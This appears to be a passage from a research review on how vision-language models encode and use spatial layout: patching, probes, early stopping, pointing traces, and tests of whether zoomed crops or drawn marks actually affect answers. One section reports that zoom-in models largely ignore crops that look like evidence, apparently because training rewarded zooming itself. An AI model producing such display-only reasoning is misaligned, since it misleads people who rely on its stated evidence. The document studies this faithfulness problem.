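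Δ = 100 × [P(m rises, matched picture) − P(m rises, control picture)]

The control picture came from a different pair and had the same correct answer as the original, so subtracting its effect helps remove the disturbance caused by mixing two runs. Matched pictures raised the margin more often than control pictures in the early and middle layers, but did so less consistently in the last layer tested. Some answers could still be read from image tokens in late layers where swapping the tokens no longer had a consistent effect.

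Δ counts a tiny shift and a complete reversal equally. The samples were small, with 18 to 25 pairs per model for three tasks and 48 to 75 for hidden shapes. Both methods treat the image as a single block, so they work wherever the information is stored but can't show whether it is in object or background tokens.

### Checkpoint readouts and forced answers

To follow the model's reasoning on the Composite task, Xu and colleagues ran two tests at each of five checkpoints: just before the reasoning, one third and two thirds of the way through it, at its last token, and just before the answer word.

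1. The checkpoint readout is a linear classifier that predicts the correct side from one token's vector at one layer.
2. The forced answer cuts off the reasoning at the checkpoint, adds a fixed phrase that introduces the answer, and compares the model's scores for "left" and "right".

The second test gives a measure of how usable the answer is at checkpoint t:

U(t) = share of pictures with a correct forced answer at t

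Before the reasoning, neither test was consistently accurate across models. Accuracy on both tests improved during the reasoning and was high for all four models by the last reasoning token. Forced answers improved earlier in the Qwen models and Gemma-4-12B than in Gemma-4-E4B. In both Gemma models, accuracy fell between the last reasoning token and the answer.

The two tests use different information. The readout sees one vector, while the forced answer can draw on the picture, the question and everything written so far. Comparing them can narrow down a failure:

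| Readout | Forced answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The model hasn't worked out the answer yet |
| Wrong | Right | The answer is available, but not readable from this vector |
| Right | Wrong | The vector contains the answer, but the model doesn't use it |

The readout is the weaker of the two because the researchers chose its layer by how well the answer could be read from it before the reasoning, when there was little information about the answer to find. For Gemma-4-E4B, this selected layer 1, where vectors have undergone very little processing.

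They also kept only pairs in which both runs ended with an answer. For the Qwen models, nearly all of these answers were correct, so high accuracy near the end is not surprising, and the rise at earlier checkpoints is more informative.

A forced answer doesn't show whether the model got it from the text so far or from the image tokens. Forcing each answer twice, with and without the image tokens, would separate the two. If the answer were right only with the image tokens, the model would still need them at that point, and if it were right both times, the text so far would be enough.

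### Stopping when the answer is ready

Xu and colleagues used forced answers to train a detector that decides when a model can stop reasoning. It checks every 256 tokens and computes

readiness = σ(w · [h, change in h, t/B] + b)

where h is the current token's vector at one layer, t is the number of reasoning tokens so far and B is the limit of 6,144. The training labels record whether a forced answer at that point was correct. When readiness crosses a threshold chosen on separate questions, the model has to answer.

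They tested it on MMStar and on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs. The table combines the results for all four models. The last two columns show the net change in correct answers, split by whether the model had finished its reasoning when left to run.

| Benchmark | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Unfinished runs | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 1,650 → 345 | 61.7% → 64.8% | +337 | −149 |
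| RealWorldQA | 1,151 → 293 | 66.0% → 69.3% | +110 | −9 |

Stopping early raised accuracy because the models answered questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. On MMStar, it made most models somewhat less accurate on questions they would have finished, so the extra reasoning had been useful there. Gemma-4-12B was the exception and became more accurate on those questions too.

For the two Qwen models on MMStar, the detector stopped at the first check on about 94% of questions. Always stopping after 256 tokens might work nearly as well for these models, and comparing that rule with the detector would show how much the detector gains from using the vectors.

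### Written reasoning against amplification

Cui and colleagues compared written reasoning with amplifying the layout signal on their 440 COCO-spatial questions. They told the models to reason step by step, re-ran every question and scored the answers under the same strict rule. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Method | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Accuracy |
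|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Written reasoning | 115 of 176 | 48 of 264 | 0.600 → 0.752 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Amplification | 65 of 176 | 17 of 264 | 0.600 → 0.709 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Written reasoning | 74 of 208 | 102 of 232 | 0.527 → 0.464 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Amplification | 47 of 208 | 43 of 232 | 0.527 → 0.536 |

Qwen is more accurate with reasoning than with amplification at this fixed strength. Reasoning makes about three times as many correct answers wrong as amplification does, but it also corrects many more wrong ones. Cui and colleagues say reasoning is no substitute for amplification, partly because of the correct answers it makes wrong. Their case is stronger for Gemma, where reasoning did more harm than good, lowering accuracy on above-below questions from 55.9% to 38.5%.

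It would help to know whether the two methods fix the same wrong answers. Amplification changes the image tokens before the model writes anything, while reasoning leaves them unchanged and adds steps afterwards. If only amplification fixes an answer, the error probably comes from how the model encodes the layout, but if only reasoning fixes it, the error more likely comes from how the model later uses the layout.

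### The giraffe and the bird

Cui and colleagues read Gemma's reasoning and found that it often described the scene correctly and then answered about the wrong object. In their example, the question was about the position of a bird relative to a giraffe. The model wrote that the giraffe was clearly above the bird, then answered "above" instead of "below".

If the description is correct, the model didn't misread the layout. It also bound each animal to the right place, because if it had swapped them, it would have written that the bird was above the giraffe. But giraffes are tall, so a model could guess that the giraffe is above the bird without looking at the picture. A correct description of a similar picture with the bird on top would rule that out.

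The mistake must then have come later, in one of two ways. The model may have mixed up the roles in the question and given the giraffe's position instead of the other object's. Or it may have had the roles right but copied "above" from its own description without reversing it.

To tell these apart, an experimenter could replace the model's sentence with "the bird is below the giraffe", which describes the same scene, and force the model to answer. If the model copies the last relation in the text, it will now answer "below". If it is answering for the giraffe, it should still answer "above".

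*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) supports treating the roles as a separate step. It swapped vectors between runs to find which tokens could restore a correct answer. The image tokens restored it best when two objects had exchanged places in the picture, and the question's tokens did when the target and reference had exchanged places in the question. In late layers, the last token could restore the final decision. For the bird, the question's tokens and the last token are therefore better places to look than the image tokens.

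Strengthening the layout signal is unlikely to fix an error like this, because the layout was already right. Cui and colleagues don't say how many of the 102 answers that became wrong with reasoning were errors of this kind, so such errors may explain most of Gemma's losses or only some of them.

### Pointing at one object at a time

Coordinates are much easier to check against a picture than free-form reasoning. Haputhanthri and Campbell studied Molmo-7B, which its developers trained to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before giving a count.

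For each point, they calculated the centre of the model's attention to the image,

x̄ = Σ x A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y)

with the same formula for y, where A(x, y) is the attention to the token at that place. The centre moved from object to object and matched the written coordinates best in layer 19. When they replaced the attention map for one point with that for another, layer 19 also had the strongest effect on the coordinates. They call the attention heads responsible "search heads".

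These swaps also suggest that the model keeps a record of which objects it has already counted. When an early object received the attention map of a later one, the model moved on to the object after the later one and skipped those in between. When a later object received the map of an earlier one, the model went on to the later object and the rest of the list rather than starting again from the earlier object.

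The method follows only the peaks of attention. Before calculating the centre, the researchers set attention to zero on every token that received less than 90% of the highest value. Weaker attention spread along a strip of background would be lost at this step, so a focused centre doesn't show that the model uses object tokens alone.

They also looked at why models make binding errors. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vectors of coloured letters were similar when the letters shared a colour or a shape, as we would expect from shared codes. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with that pattern and at 0.63 with one in which every combination has its own code. When the model searched for a particular letter in a particular colour, it attended mostly to letters that shared one of the two features. After it was trained to point, it attended much less to these distractors.

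Training to point also generalised better than training to answer directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to count up to 10 shapes and tested on 11 to 15. The direct-answer version fell to 0% on the larger counts, while the pointing version still did well. Performance was best when the model wrote each coordinate immediately before describing the object. It was lower when dots replaced the coordinates, so the benefit doesn't come just from writing more tokens.

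A pointing trace makes some errors easy to diagnose. If the coordinates miss the object, the model failed to locate it. If the coordinates are right but the colour is wrong, the model failed to bind the colour to the object. If the whole list is right but the total is wrong, the error is in the final answer.

### Do the added pictures matter?

Some models add pictures to their reasoning, for example by zooming in on part of the image. The model may not use these pictures to reach its answer, even though they look like evidence for it.

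*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that zoom in, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one condition, the researchers replaced each zoomed-in crop with a crop from the wrong part of the image. In another, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs.

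| Model | Questions | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | All | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| DeepEyes | Spatial relations | −15.8 | −1.3 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | All | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Spatial relations | −2.8 | 0.0 |

Wrong crops had no statistically significant effects. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops. But the models still had the full photograph and the text written after the original crop, which may already have described what the crop showed. The wrong crop therefore removed little information. A mistake in the text is also a stronger change than a wrong crop, since it can point directly to a wrong answer.

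They then asked GPT-4o to answer the questions from DeepEyes's crops alone. It was right on 85.4% of questions about an object's attributes but only 19.4% of those about spatial relations. This makes sense because a tight crop around one object often leaves out the other object and everything between them.

The researchers suggest that training rewarded these models for zooming in, whether or not they zoomed in on the right place. They trained a model with an extra reward for small crops that were enough to answer the question. GPT-4o could answer 55.3% of the spatial questions from this model's crops, compared with 34.7% from Pixel-Reasoner's. Wrong crops also lowered the new model's accuracy on V* Bench by a statistically significant 3.7 points. But models with more faithful crops didn't consistently answer more accurately.

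Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, used 1,200 problems that a model could not reliably solve from a caption. They compared four ways of answering:

- reasoning in text only
- planning marks on the picture, such as highlights or lines, without drawing them
- planning the marks and seeing the picture with them drawn
- seeing a plausible but wrong version of the marked picture

Because this test changes pictures instead of internal vectors, it also works on closed models.

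| Model | Text only | Planned marks | Drawn marks | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Three of the four models did better with text alone than with the marks drawn, and the fourth, o3, gained only 0.3 points from the marks. But wrong marks lowered every model's accuracy. The drop was largest in three-dimensional scenes, where average accuracy across models fell from 63.6% with the correct marks to 50.0% with the wrong ones. A model can therefore rely on a marked picture without benefiting from it.

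Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score one important step in each answer from 0 to 1. The models nearly always chose a relevant mark (0.96–0.99), but the drawing tool often failed to draw it correctly (0.59–0.63). Scores for using the resulting picture ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and were highest for Qwen3-VL-32B, the least accurate model. In three-dimensional scenes, wrong marks lowered accuracy by 15.5 points when this score was 1 and by 3.5 points when it was 0. The score therefore seems to measure whether answers really depend on the picture in those scenes, though the link was weaker for diagrams and everyday scenes.

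The two experiments are compatible because they test different things. A crop from the wrong place is mostly irrelevant to the question, so it tests whether the answer depends on the crop the model selected. Adding a misleading mark gives the model false evidence and shows whether the answer changes to fit it. A full test of a visual step would use both, along with a version in which the step's image is missing.

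### Concepts that take several words

The logit lens and related methods usually return single vocabulary entries, which makes ideas like "third from the left" hard to read out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents a readout for concepts that take several text tokens. In its example, a sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Before the model writes "event horizon", the method reads "black hole" from the model's vectors, while a token-by-token readout finds only "black".

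The method, called Concept Lens, has two stages:

1. Use an existing readout to find likely first words, and have the model complete each one into a full concept.
2. Put each candidate into a fixed, unrelated prompt and extract a vector for it. Then rank the candidates by how closely their vectors match the one under study.

They tested it on five language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, with 2,400 sentences that each hinted at a concept without naming it. The right concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of sentences on average, depending on the readout used for first words, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that used a fixed list of concepts. When they added the right concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten 80–99% of the time, so the method's main weakness is finding candidates. They also replaced one concept's vector with another's, which brought the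 answer for the new concept into the model's top ten in 28–61% of cases.

Gong and colleagues ran these tests only on text. The concept has several words, but the method reads it from one token's vector, so it would not by itself recover a layout spread across many image tokens.

This kind of readout could be more useful on the text tokens of a vision-language model. In layers 20–22 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the last token of the three-squares prompt seems to hold either "third in the row" or "to the right of the reference". Both are phrases, so we could use the readout to compare them directly.

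### Following the layout through an answer

Cui and colleagues call for methods to analyse information spread over many tokens as models write longer outputs. No study seems to have followed the layout signal itself through a long answer yet. Haputhanthri and Campbell follow attention from object to object, and Xu and colleagues follow the answer to the Composite question. *SpatialProbe* (2026) reads three-dimensional layout at four points, from the image embeddings of an object to the last token of the prompt, all before the model writes anything.

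The image tokens stay fixed while the model writes, so a position probe would find the same strips in them at token 300 as at token 1. But the model may stop using them as the answer grows, and more of the layout may move into the text.

The three-squares pictures would suit an experiment on this. The model would describe the scene and then work through a longer question about it. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would do the following:

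1. Replace the keys and values of the red and blue strips with those from the reversed picture, at every layer.
2. Force an answer and record whether it follows the old order or the new one.
3. Repeat this with the squares alone, and with equally many background tokens from elsewhere.
4. Leave the image alone and replace the vectors of the text written so far with those from a run on the reversed picture, keeping the words the same.

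If the strips carry the order, replacing them should change early answers. The effect should fade once the model has written the order down or copied it into its text tokens. The fourth step would help distinguish these two cases, since it changes the vectors without changing the words. The text would have to leave the order unstated at first, because a sentence like "red is on the left" would conflict with the reversed picture, and the answer might follow the text.
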